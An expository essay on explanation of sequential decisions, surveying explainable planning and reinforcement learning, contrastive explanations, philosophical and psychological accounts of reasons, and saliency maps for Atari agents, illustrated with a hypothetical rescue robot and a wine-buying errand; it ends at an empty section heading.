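# Forms of explanation for sequential decisions, in humans and machines

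## What there is to explain when a decision unfolds over time

A sequential decision is a choice of actions over time in which each action affects later situations and options. Examples include a driver's route, a chess game, and a robot's errand through a building. People explain such decisions to each other every day, as when a traveller tells a colleague why she took the earlier flight. Researchers in artificial intelligence want machines to explain their decisions too, and two fields work on this problem. Explainable planning concerns programs that work out a course of action in advance from a description of the world. Explainable reinforcement learning concerns programs that learn how to act by trial and error, from rewards. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to sort them.

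### From a single label to a chain of actions

Much of the earlier work on explaining AI dealt with classification, where a program takes one input and returns one label. When a bank's program refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might be that the applicant has no collateral. When a vision program labels a photograph "cat", the explanation may be a saliency map, an image marking the regions that most affected the output. In both cases, the explanation refers to something both parties already have when the question is asked.

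*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives three reasons why decisions over time are harder to explain. The constraints may be too complex for a person to reason through. The person watching may expect the machine to do something else. The interaction may also last so long that the world changes.

A hypothetical rescue robot enters a damaged building to reach a casualty in a room at the far end. Its commander stands outside with a floor plan that shows a short corridor leading straight to the room, and she expects the robot to use it. Instead, she sees on her screen that the robot turns away from the corridor and starts a long detour through another wing. The robot's camera has detected rubble in the corridor, which her floor plan doesn't show.

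A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which passages are open, and how much charge it has left. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, and a *transition* is the change of state that follows. Each action has a *cost*, such as the time it takes, or earns a *reward*. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions meant to reach a goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot may meet, even those that never come up.

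Planning programs usually specify what must be true before each action and what the action changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a state as a set of true facts, and gives each action preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. Moving from the hall to the stairwell requires the fact "robot in hall", deletes it and adds "robot in stairwell". A plan is valid if its actions, executed in order, end in a state that satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

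The Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p⟩, is the standard description of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy π gives an action π(s) for each state, or a probability for each action in that state. The *return* is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

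The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the return a robot can expect if it starts there and follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. One action earns 5 immediately and nothing after that, while another earns nothing for two steps and then 10. The first has a value of 5 and the second has a value of 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, so a program that maximises return picks the second, even though it brings no immediate reward.

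That number determines the choice, but it would not help the commander. If asked why the robot turned left, a program could report that left had the higher value, which only means that left seemed best. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) warn against such answers, such as replying "because it got me closer to the goal" to "why did you do that?". They think the questioner wants knowledge that she lacks and believes the system has.

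### Where the reason for a step lies

The reason for a step often lies in the future. Fox and her co-authors describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looks pointless at that hour, but it is meant to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand is so high that the network has no slack to change its configuration. Someone who inspected only the afternoon's readings could easily miss the reason.

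The explanation may also lie in a path that nobody took. To show the commander that the corridor was a bad idea, the robot has to work out what would have happened there. Fox and her co-authors propose running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the human's preferred action, and planning again from the resulting state. But the planner may undo the inserted action and return to its original plan. The robot would enter the corridor, back out, and take the detour after all, so the comparison would show only what the pointless trip added. Forbidding a return to the disputed state helps a little, but the planner can still rejoin the old plan a few steps later. Even when the two plans differ, somebody has to choose how to compare them, since one may be longer and the other more expensive.

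Goals and constraints that an observer cannot see also need explaining. Sreedharan and his co-authors draw a small grid on which a robot could be heading for any of three destinations. Some opening moves reveal the destination, while others fit all three equally well. In a second grid, the robot avoids the straight route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, a sensible detour that looks foolish to anyone who has forgotten about the arm.

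A learned policy adds another difficulty, because a single run shows only the states the robot visited. The commander can watch the whole rescue and still not know what the robot would have done if the stairwell had been on fire.

### What people ask, and the foil

Questions tend to start where behaviour and expectation part, and the behaviour need not be bad. Sreedharan and his co-authors give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. Fox and her co-authors list six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

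- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
- Why is your way more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan now?
- Why do I not need to replan now?

The second question states an alternative, and the first usually implies one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, reports as one of its main findings that people ask why one event happened *instead of* another. The other event is the *foil*, and an explanation of why one course was taken rather than a foil is a *contrastive explanation*.

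An answer to a "why" question can miss the point if it assumes the wrong foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, when the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. The commander's question, "why are you going that way?", can be misread in the same way. If her foil is the corridor, the answer is the rubble. If it is staying outside, the answer is the casualty. If it is a different detour, through the basement, the rubble doesn't explain the choice, because both detours avoid it.

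Foils can also be partial. Chakraborti and his co-authors point out that the foil in "Why is the corridor not in your plan?" is every plan that includes the corridor, while "Why this plan?" contrasts the plan with all the others.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, a parcel delivery and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The viewers wrote 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why", and the researchers classed 89.9% of the total as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan. This is limited evidence of how often people ask contrastive questions, because the instructions for two of the three videos asked for questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which invites "why", and the coders often supplied the contrast themselves. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan, which the coders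 read as "rather than not being in it". Only 35 questions were classed as ones where the viewer had a specific other action in mind.

A larger study had very different results. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The most common kind, at 21.4%, asked for plain details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients went into the salad. Why-questions made up 9.8%, and 28% of those stated a contrast. Questions about future actions, including "what next?", made up 4.3%. Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. They gave the highest ratings to questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure its work was correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest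 average rating.

The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Krarup and colleagues set out to study people who already knew the planning problem well, and let them rewatch each animation until they ran out of questions. Wachowiak and colleagues showed people either clips of about 35 seconds, cut between key moments, or a bare list of chores done while the owner was out. Half of their prompts asked for questions that went beyond the clip. People who do not yet know what happened ask about that first. An anecdote in Krarup and colleagues' paper fits this reading. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users first asked about the model as a whole, and turned to individual actions once they understood and trusted it. "Why this rather than that?" is therefore a central question about sequential decisions, but robots will face other questions too.

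### Medium and content

The commander may be puzzled because her *mental model*, meaning what she believes about the robot's situation, abilities, goals and costs, differs from the robot's own. Or she may have all the facts but be unable to work through them. Chakraborti and his co-authors treat these as separate problems. *Model reconciliation* addresses the first by correcting the listener's mental model until the plan looks right in it. For the second, a simpler version of the task or a dialogue about alternatives may be enough.

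Neither description determines the form of the explanation. Sreedharan and his co-authors distinguish two broad types. A *pointing explanation* indicates parts of something that both parties can perceive, while a *symbolic explanation* uses a vocabulary they share. For a decision that unfolds over time, pointing means picking out stretches of recorded experience. One example is a region of a video followed from frame to frame, which Sreedharan and his co-authors call a *space-time signal tube*. To explain the earlier flight this way, the traveller would have to replay scenes from her week.

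They link pointing to *tacit knowledge*, which people show in skilled performance but cannot readily put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. They link symbols to *explicit knowledge*, which people can state, such as the rules for changing trains on a cheap ticket. The link is a tendency at most. Basketball is largely a tacit skill, yet players say "pick and roll" for a manoeuvre in which one of them blocks a defender and then cuts towards the basket.

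"Pointing" and "symbolic" describe an explanation's *medium*, raw experience or shared symbols, while "model-based" describes its *content*, what it conveys, so the three are not rival kinds of explanation. Content can be a feature of the input, a concept, a difference between two models, a cause or a goal, and either medium can convey most of these. The rescue robot could use any of the following.

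| Content | By pointing | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Highlights the part of the camera image that most affected its turn | "The lower left of the image mattered most" |
| Concept | Shows earlier footage of blocked passages beside the present view | "That is rubble" |
| Model difference | Marks the blockage on the commander's floor plan | "Your plan shows the corridor clear, and it is blocked" |
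| Cause and consequence | Plays a simulation in which it enters the corridor and stops | "If I went in, the rubble would stop me" |
| Goal | Lights up the room at the far end | "I am going to the casualty" |

The mark on the floor plan corrects a model by pointing. It also shows that the two media overlap, because a floor plan is itself a notation in which lines stand for walls. Mixing them is common. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems need a symbolic interface for talking with people, however the systems work internally, but they do not want it to be the only channel. They suggest, for instance, that a saliency map could help a person supply a concept the system lacks.

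Saulières separates the target of an explanation from the way a method provides it, and finds three targets in reinforcement learning: a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. "Rubble" may explain the robot's left turn without helping the commander understand its policy.

### Faithful, understood, satisfying

An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the decision. Sreedharan and his co-authors, who call this soundness, tie it to a commitment: if the explanation for refusing the loan is missing collateral, and the applicant then produces it, the refusal should be reversed. The robot's explanation can be checked in the same way, by clearing the rubble and seeing whether the robot now takes the corridor.

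Whether the commander *understands* the explanation is a separate question. Testing whether she can predict what the robot will do at the next blocked passage is a better check than asking her. A complete log of the robot's action values might be perfectly faithful and still leave her unable to make that prediction. So might a formal proof that the plan is optimal, which only another program could verify in full.

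An explanation is *satisfying* if the listener is content with it, and this is the easiest of the three to fake. Sreedharan and his co-authors note that people may be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear, and warn against training systems to produce whatever explanations please users. Wachowiak and colleagues similarly worry that when a robot answers through a language model, the model may make up a plausible account if it has no access to records of what the robot did.

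An explanation can correctly justify a plan without revealing how the program found it, and this complicates faithfulness more for plans than for labels. Chakraborti and his co-authors hold that the point of explaining a plan is to establish some property of it, for instance that it is optimal. If the robot shows the commander that every route through the corridor fails, she has a good reason to accept the detour, even if the robot never considered the corridor and chose the detour by habit.

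## How people explain what they and others do

When people explain an action, they usually mention a goal. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several accounts of why that satisfies a listener and what else a good explanation needs. An ordinary errand is enough to compare them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a telephone call in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The caller, presumably her husband, is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. Someone who overhears only her side can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle.

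### Treating someone as a rational agent

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* is to work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, roughly as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* is to assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will further its goals based on those beliefs.

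The eavesdropper takes the intentional stance. Dennett imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, that the car will avoid a collision by slowing down at a junction five miles from the house. The eavesdropper knows nothing about the junction. She did know that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car, which would look like magic to the Martian.

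Goals are useful for explaining a sequence because they stay the same when the steps change. Miller reports that the psychologist Fritz Heider called this *equifinality* and considered it the mark of intentional action. Romeo will climb or knock down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings stop at a wall between them and a magnet. If the first wine shop is shut, the husband will presumably try another, and "he wanted wine for dinner" explains either route, while a list of turns and braking points covers only the route he took.

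The intentional stance sacrifices detail. Dennett notes that in a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them. An observer using the intentional stance can narrow the options to those few, but often can't tell which one the player will choose. "She wanted to win" therefore explains why a player avoided most of the legal moves, but seldom why she played the one she did.

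Dennett also has an unusual view of what makes such an explanation true. He thinks a system believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, whether or not its head contains a matching sentence. An obvious objection is that even a lectern could then count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to a lectern predicts nothing we did not already know, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. He accepts that the stance breaks down when people contradict or deceive themselves, and thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs they hold. If he is right, some questions about whether a person's explanation is faithful have no answer.

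### Reasons, and what lies behind them

Dennett's account treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction, whereas the psychologist Bertram Malle studied the explanations people actually give. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) compares "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well." The "because" clause is the same, but in the first sentence wanting to do well is Anne's *reason* for studying, while in the second it is only a *cause* of her nerves, which she did not choose.

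Malle and his co-authors define reasons as the beliefs and desires in light of which a person forms an intention. Someone who explains an action by giving a reason assumes that the person acting was aware of that reason, which is why "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, though she didn't know he had" makes no sense. The explainer also assumes that the action follows by practical logic, meaning that Anne wanted something, believed that inviting Ben would bring it about, and so intended to invite him.

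People do not explain every intentional action by reasons, however. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" explains something Kim chose, but nobody imagines her thinking "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Malle and his co-authors call this a *causal history of reasons*. It covers upbringing, culture, personality, unconscious motives and anything else that shaped a person's reasons without being one of them. Malle's scheme, as Miller sets it out, adds *enabling factors*, which explain how an action succeeded and leave aside why the person attempted it. The husband's stop at the shop could draw any of these:

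- A desire: "He wanted wine for dinner."
- A belief: "There was none in the house."
- A causal history: "In his family, nobody serves guests without wine."
- An enabling factor: "The shop stays open late."

A speaker who says "He thought there was none in the house" cites the same belief but sounds less sure that it was true.

Malle and his co-authors used this scheme to test an old claim in social psychology, that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. Malle's earlier meta-analysis of 173 studies had found an average difference close to zero (between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations), although textbooks treat the claim as settled. In the first of six new studies, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain something they had done and something another person had done, and wrote down the explanations. Coders then sorted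 438 explanations of 216 behaviours.

The results again did not support the old claim, but they did show a clear difference in how students used reasons and causal histories. Students gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories when explaining their own intentional actions, compared with 0.70 and 1.14 when explaining other people's. They also cited beliefs far more often when explaining their own actions (0.90 against 0.32). In each of the other five studies, people also gave more reasons for their own actions than for those of others.

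One cause of the gap is that an onlooker knows less about what the actor is thinking. She can guess that a man buying wine before dinner wants to drink it with dinner, as people usually do, but she is much less likely to guess that he believes the last bottle was finished on Sunday. Another cause is the wish to make the actor look good, since reasons make a person look more thoughtful and in control than causal histories do. In the sixth study, ordinary observers gave 1.04 reasons per action, while observers who were managing the impression they gave of the actor gave 1.81, about as many as the actors themselves (1.79). People can therefore give more reasons when they want someone to look good, without learning anything new about why the person acted.

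In *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, Böhm and Pfister (2015) propose an alternative to Malle's categories. They use seven, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, to classify both behaviours and explanations. In their model, people infer different causes for each type of behaviour.

### Choosing what to mention

All of the answers about the wine could be true at once, so the husband has to choose which one to give. Miller finds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a chain that may be endless. He remarks that most adults can tell a child why a ball stops bouncing, though the causes go back to the Big Bang.

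The philosopher Peter Lipton's *Difference Condition*, as *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) presents it, requires an answer to "why this rather than that?" to cite something that differs between the two cases. If the foil is a magpie, saying that a bird has a beak, feathers and wings doesn't answer the question, because magpies have them too. The answer should mention the magpie's white colouring or its larger wingspan.

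Suppose a neighbour asks why the husband turned off at the shops rather than driving straight home. "His wife asked for wine" explains the choice, because without that request he would have had no reason to turn off. Saying that he was on his way to dinner would not explain it, since he would have been going to dinner either way. As with the rescue robot's detour, a different foil would call for a different answer.

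Lipton thought contrastive questions were generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that such an answer can be complete even when nobody knows all the causes. Lipton argued that answering the plain question "why did he stop?" as if it meant "why did he stop rather than not stop?" requires listing every cause of the stop. In practice the listener has to guess a narrower foil.

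He also required that the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, because otherwise it is unclear where to begin explaining the difference. Sequences of actions often meet this requirement. Two routes home, for example, can be identical up to one junction. The difference that explains the choice may still come after the junction, such as a dinner that has not happened yet. The foil can also come from the same sequence. Miller reviews a type of question, from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, that contrasts an object at one time with the same object at another, such as "Why did he race along the main road and then crawl through the village?"

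According to Miller, most writers on the subject think every why-question has a foil, but Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think a curious person may simply want the unbroken chain of events, while surprise prompts contrastive questions. The household-robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues gives their view some support, since most of its why-questions stated no contrast. Defenders of the majority view can reply that those questions had unstated foils. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test.

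Explainers also adjust to what the listener already knows. Miller describes research by Kashima and colleagues in which people left out an actor's beliefs when these were clear to the listener. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to the patient. The boss in the passenger seat already knows about the dinner, so he needs to hear only "we're out of wine". If he wrongly believed that the shops lay on the direct road home, his host would have to correct that first. On Miller's reading of the evidence, a statistic such as "most people on this road stop at the shop" will not satisfy him, because he will still wonder why they do.

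### Four modes of explanation

The accounts so far concern what people cite. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations into four *modes* by how people frame what they cite.

| Mode | What it does | The stop for wine |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Cites a goal, purpose, desire or intention | "He stopped to get wine for dinner" |
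| Mechanistic | Cites something that came before and led to the action | "He stopped because his wife had rung off with a request" |
| Counterfactual | Says how things could have turned out differently | "With wine in the house, he would have driven straight home" |
| Descriptive | Restates what happened | "He pulled in, went into the shop and came out with a bottle" |

Gyevnar and colleagues do not count description as explanation in the strict sense, but they include it because people often offer it as an explanation. They note that some writers call the counterfactual mode "contrastive", and they used that word in their instructions to participants. Miller distinguishes the two. In his sense, a counterfactual changes a *cause* (there was wine in the house), whereas the foil in a contrastive explanation is a different *outcome* (he drove straight home). This distinction affects how to interpret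 Gyevnar and colleagues' results.

They built 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car coloured blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another, a ball rolls onto the road and the car brakes sharply as a child runs out from behind a truck. Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was heading and asked them to do four things:

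- "Describe the actions of the blue car."
- Explain why it "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal".
- Explain how it "was influenced in the scenario to take these actions".
- "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions."

The researchers used these prompts to elicit explanations in the descriptive, teleological, mechanistic and counterfactual modes, respectively. They called the vehicle a "self-driving car" throughout for half of the participants and a "car" for the other half. After cleaning the data, they had 361 descriptions and 986 other answers.

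A separate group of 382 people then rated the 986 explanations. Each person saw one scene and 13 explanations of it, and scored on five-point scales how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. They also scored how detailed, satisfying and complete it was, and the researchers averaged these last three scores into one measure of quality. Each explanation received five to seven sets of ratings. The researchers have published the collection as a dataset named HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

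People did not keep to the mode requested. Of the 986 answers, 719 (73%) combined at least two modes. This figure depends on the researchers' cut-off, which counted a mode as present if its average rating was 3 or more or, for contrast, if a majority of raters saw one. Some plain descriptions also included purposes. A keyword search found purpose-like phrases in 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%). One participant, asked only to describe, wrote that the car waited at the crossing "for pedestrians to cross before moving forward". The 38% is a rough count, because the most frequent phrase by far was "wait to", and the list included "have to" and "need to", which can express necessity without purpose.

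Perceived purpose was the best predictor of an explanation's rated quality. The more an explanation seemed to deal with the car's goals, the better people rated it, even if its author had been answering the mechanistic or counterfactual prompt. To compare predictors, the researchers removed one at a time from their statistical model and measured the fit with the Akaike Information Criterion, on which lower is better. The score was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and 14,108 without other road users. Perceived purpose also best predicted whether people thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

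There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the same person scored an explanation's purposefulness and quality within a minute or so, and someone who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on both. Second, the raters, unlike the writers, had not been told where the car was heading, so they may have valued an explanation that mentioned the destination more for that fact than for its mode.

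The wording of the prompt, which the researchers did control, had much less effect. Answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored higher than answers to the counterfactual one, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. Both differences are statistically reliable but small. Scores varied far more among answers to the same prompt. In the crossing scene, published answers to the teleological prompt ranged from 2.06, for "It just followed the directions", to 4.8, for an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe.

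Even the small difference is hard to interpret, because the counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, not for why the car acted, and added that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. The raters then judged the answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. Some answers still scored well. One person wrote that the car could have sped up at once "if there were no pedestrians", which scored 4.33. Another wrote that the car could have kept going, "maybe hitting the people walking", which scored 2.13. The teleological prompt asked why the car acted as it did "over different actions", which is itself a contrastive question. The experiment therefore suggests that people slightly prefer answers to a why-question when they want to know why, and it doesn't support the idea that they dislike contrast.

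Calling the vehicle a "self-driving car" rather than a "car" made no detectable difference to how purposeful the explanations were or how highly they were rated. The Bayes factors of 0.02 mean that the data were about fifty times more probable if the label had no effect than if it had one. People who give explanations therefore seem as ready to attribute purposes to a machine as to a car that they presumably took to have a human driver. It is unclear whether the same is true of people who receive explanations, because the raters' questions called every vehicle a self-driving car.

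Gyevnar and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) that had the opposite result. Participants saw an algorithm decide whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read a causal explanation, that drinking five units had put the person over the limit. Others read a counterfactual explanation, that with three units the person would have been under it. Participants found the counterfactual explanation more satisfying.

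According to Gyevnar and colleagues, the alcohol task follows a simple rule, whereas a car in traffic is complex enough for people to treat it as an agent with goals. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways too. The alcohol counterfactual gives the listener a second point on the scale, which the causal statement does not, and so shows roughly where the limit lies. Celar and Byrne's participants also read short, matched sentences about the decision, while the driving raters read explanations that 54 other people had typed in response to differently worded requests. A fair test would use explanations of the same scene in both modes, in sentences of equal length that answer the same question. It should also measure whether people can predict the car's next move, which the driving study did not do.

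### Whether people know their own reasons

Everyone in the driving study explained the car's actions as an observer. The husband explaining his own stop seems more likely to know the reasons for it. However, a well-known line of research suggests that people often don't know the reasons they acted on, though Malle and colleagues assume that they normally do.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases offer a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that item, as an onlooker could,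 rather than observing what influenced them.

Malle's distinction between a reason and its causal history allows a milder conclusion. A shopper who says she chose the right-hand pair for its finer knit may be reporting a belief she really held and acted on. She would then be right about her reason, and the pair's position would be part of that reason's causal history. It would have led her, without her knowing, to see a finer knit where there was none.

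That reply does not work for *choice blindness*. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which cannot have been reasons for their original choice.

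Critics have questioned how broadly these findings apply. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that in many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on, each participant saw only one version of the situation and so could not notice what the researchers had varied. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that reports are most reliable when people say aloud what they are attending to during a task, and least reliable when an experimenter asks them afterwards for general causes. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment but first had an interviewer guide some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Those participants detected the switch 80% of the time. People may therefore have more access to how they make choices than they ordinarily use.

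Choosing between stockings or faces is also a quick choice between similar things, with nothing at stake and no next step. On an errand, by contrast, the husband has to keep the wine in mind from the phone call to the turn-off, or he will drive straight past the shops, so at least that goal must be available to him while he acts. Much of the rest of the drive, such as which lane he takes, probably runs on habit, and if someone asks about the lane he may invent an answer as readily as the people holding the wrong photograph. His sincerity won't show whether he is reporting a real reason or inventing one. Changing the situation might, as clearing the rubble would for the robot. Someone could tell him that there is a bottle at home after all and see whether he still turns off.

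## Explaining by pointing to what was seen and done

Someone who might be inventing her reasons can instead show the listener what happened. The rescue robot could give a pointing explanation by sending its commander the camera image with the rubble highlighted, replaying the seconds in which it turned away from the corridor, or playing a simulation in which it goes in and gets stuck.

Kambhampati and colleagues use "space-time signal tube" as a general name for the raw data, such as images and videos, that people and machines can exchange without symbols. Their examples are highlighted regions of an image and recorded movements. Outlining the rubble in each frame of the robot's video and stacking the outlines would form a tube. A region of a single image is a very short tube, and a complete clip is a tube as wide as the picture.

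### What a listener has to infer

Suppose the commander sees only a camera image with a bright patch over its lower left corner. The patch covers some rubble, a shadow, a stretch of grey floor and the bottom of a door frame, so she can't tell which of them affected the robot, or whether it would react the same way to rubble elsewhere. She will probably guess from what she knows about buildings and robots.

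Her guess will be right if the robot responds to the features she has in mind. But if all the rubble in its training was dark, the robot may have learned to avoid dark patches, and it would also turn away from a puddle. The highlighted image would look the same in either case. Pointing therefore leaves the listener to work out part of the explanation, which Kambhampati and colleagues doubt people can do in complex tasks.

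### Regions of an image

Saulières counts 32 works that produce saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents, and most experiments use Atari 2600 games. There are three ways to compute the maps. Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to estimate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Attention methods, which account for 15 of the 32 works, use networks that weight parts of the input differently, and display those weights.

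Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a perturbation method for agents that see the game as an 80-by-80 grid of grey pixels. At each step, the agent's network produces a raw score for every action, which it converts into probabilities, and an estimate of the state's value. To find out how much the area around pixel (i, j) matters at time t, the method goes through four steps:

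1. Blur the whole frame I_t slightly to get a second image, A(I_t).
2. Make a mask M(i, j), which is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades out a few pixels away.
3. Blend the two images, so that the frame becomes blurry only around the chosen pixel: Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t) ⊙ M(i, j), where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
4. Give the network the altered frame, leave all earlier frames as they were, and compare the raw scores π_u before and after: S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖².

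The last formula squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the procedure at every fifth pixel in each direction and use blue to mark the areas where the result is large. They do the same with the value estimate to make a second map, which they colour red.

Suppose that in Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the raw scores for moving up, staying and moving down are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0, then S is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0), or 1. If blurring an empty corner changes them to 2, 0.9 and 0, then S is 0.005. The map will be bright at the ball and dark in the corner.

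Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because it removes information without adding much. Covering the ball with a grey square would introduce new edges and a new colour. A grey square might also make an image classifier more confident that the image contains an elephant. Gradient methods have a similar weakness, since they rely on pixel changes that may not correspond to anything that could appear on the screen.

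Because the formula squares each change, a region that favours moving up can look the same as one that counts against it. The score also combines the changes for all actions. If blurring a region raised every raw score by 1, from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1, S would be 1.5, higher than for the ball. Yet the agent would behave exactly as before, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. *Explain Your Move* (2019) tries to correct for such effects by measuring how specifically a change affects the action in question and giving less weight to regions that mainly affect other actions. In its tests with chess players, its maps were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

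Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. When they watched it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. They concluded the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved in the same way.

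The ball could also be dark on the map because the agent remembers earlier frames and the method blurs only the current one. If those frames had already shown the agent the ball's course, blurring the ball at the last moment would change the policy very little. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately, by shrinking its contents by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation, although they warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A dark region is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores what is there. A better test would be to change the opponent's habits and see whether the shot still worked.

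They also tested the method on agents whose strategy they already knew. They added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Some agents got correct hints, while control agents got random ones. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly because the hint pixels lit up for the agents that relied on them.

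They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 15 chose the agent that used the hints and 11 chose the control. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 8 chose the hint user and 18 chose the control. Five couldn't tell in either round. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching a second time. This was also an easy case for saliency maps, because the hint pixels were not part of the game and viewers who saw them highlighted had little left to infer.

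### Testing what people read into the maps

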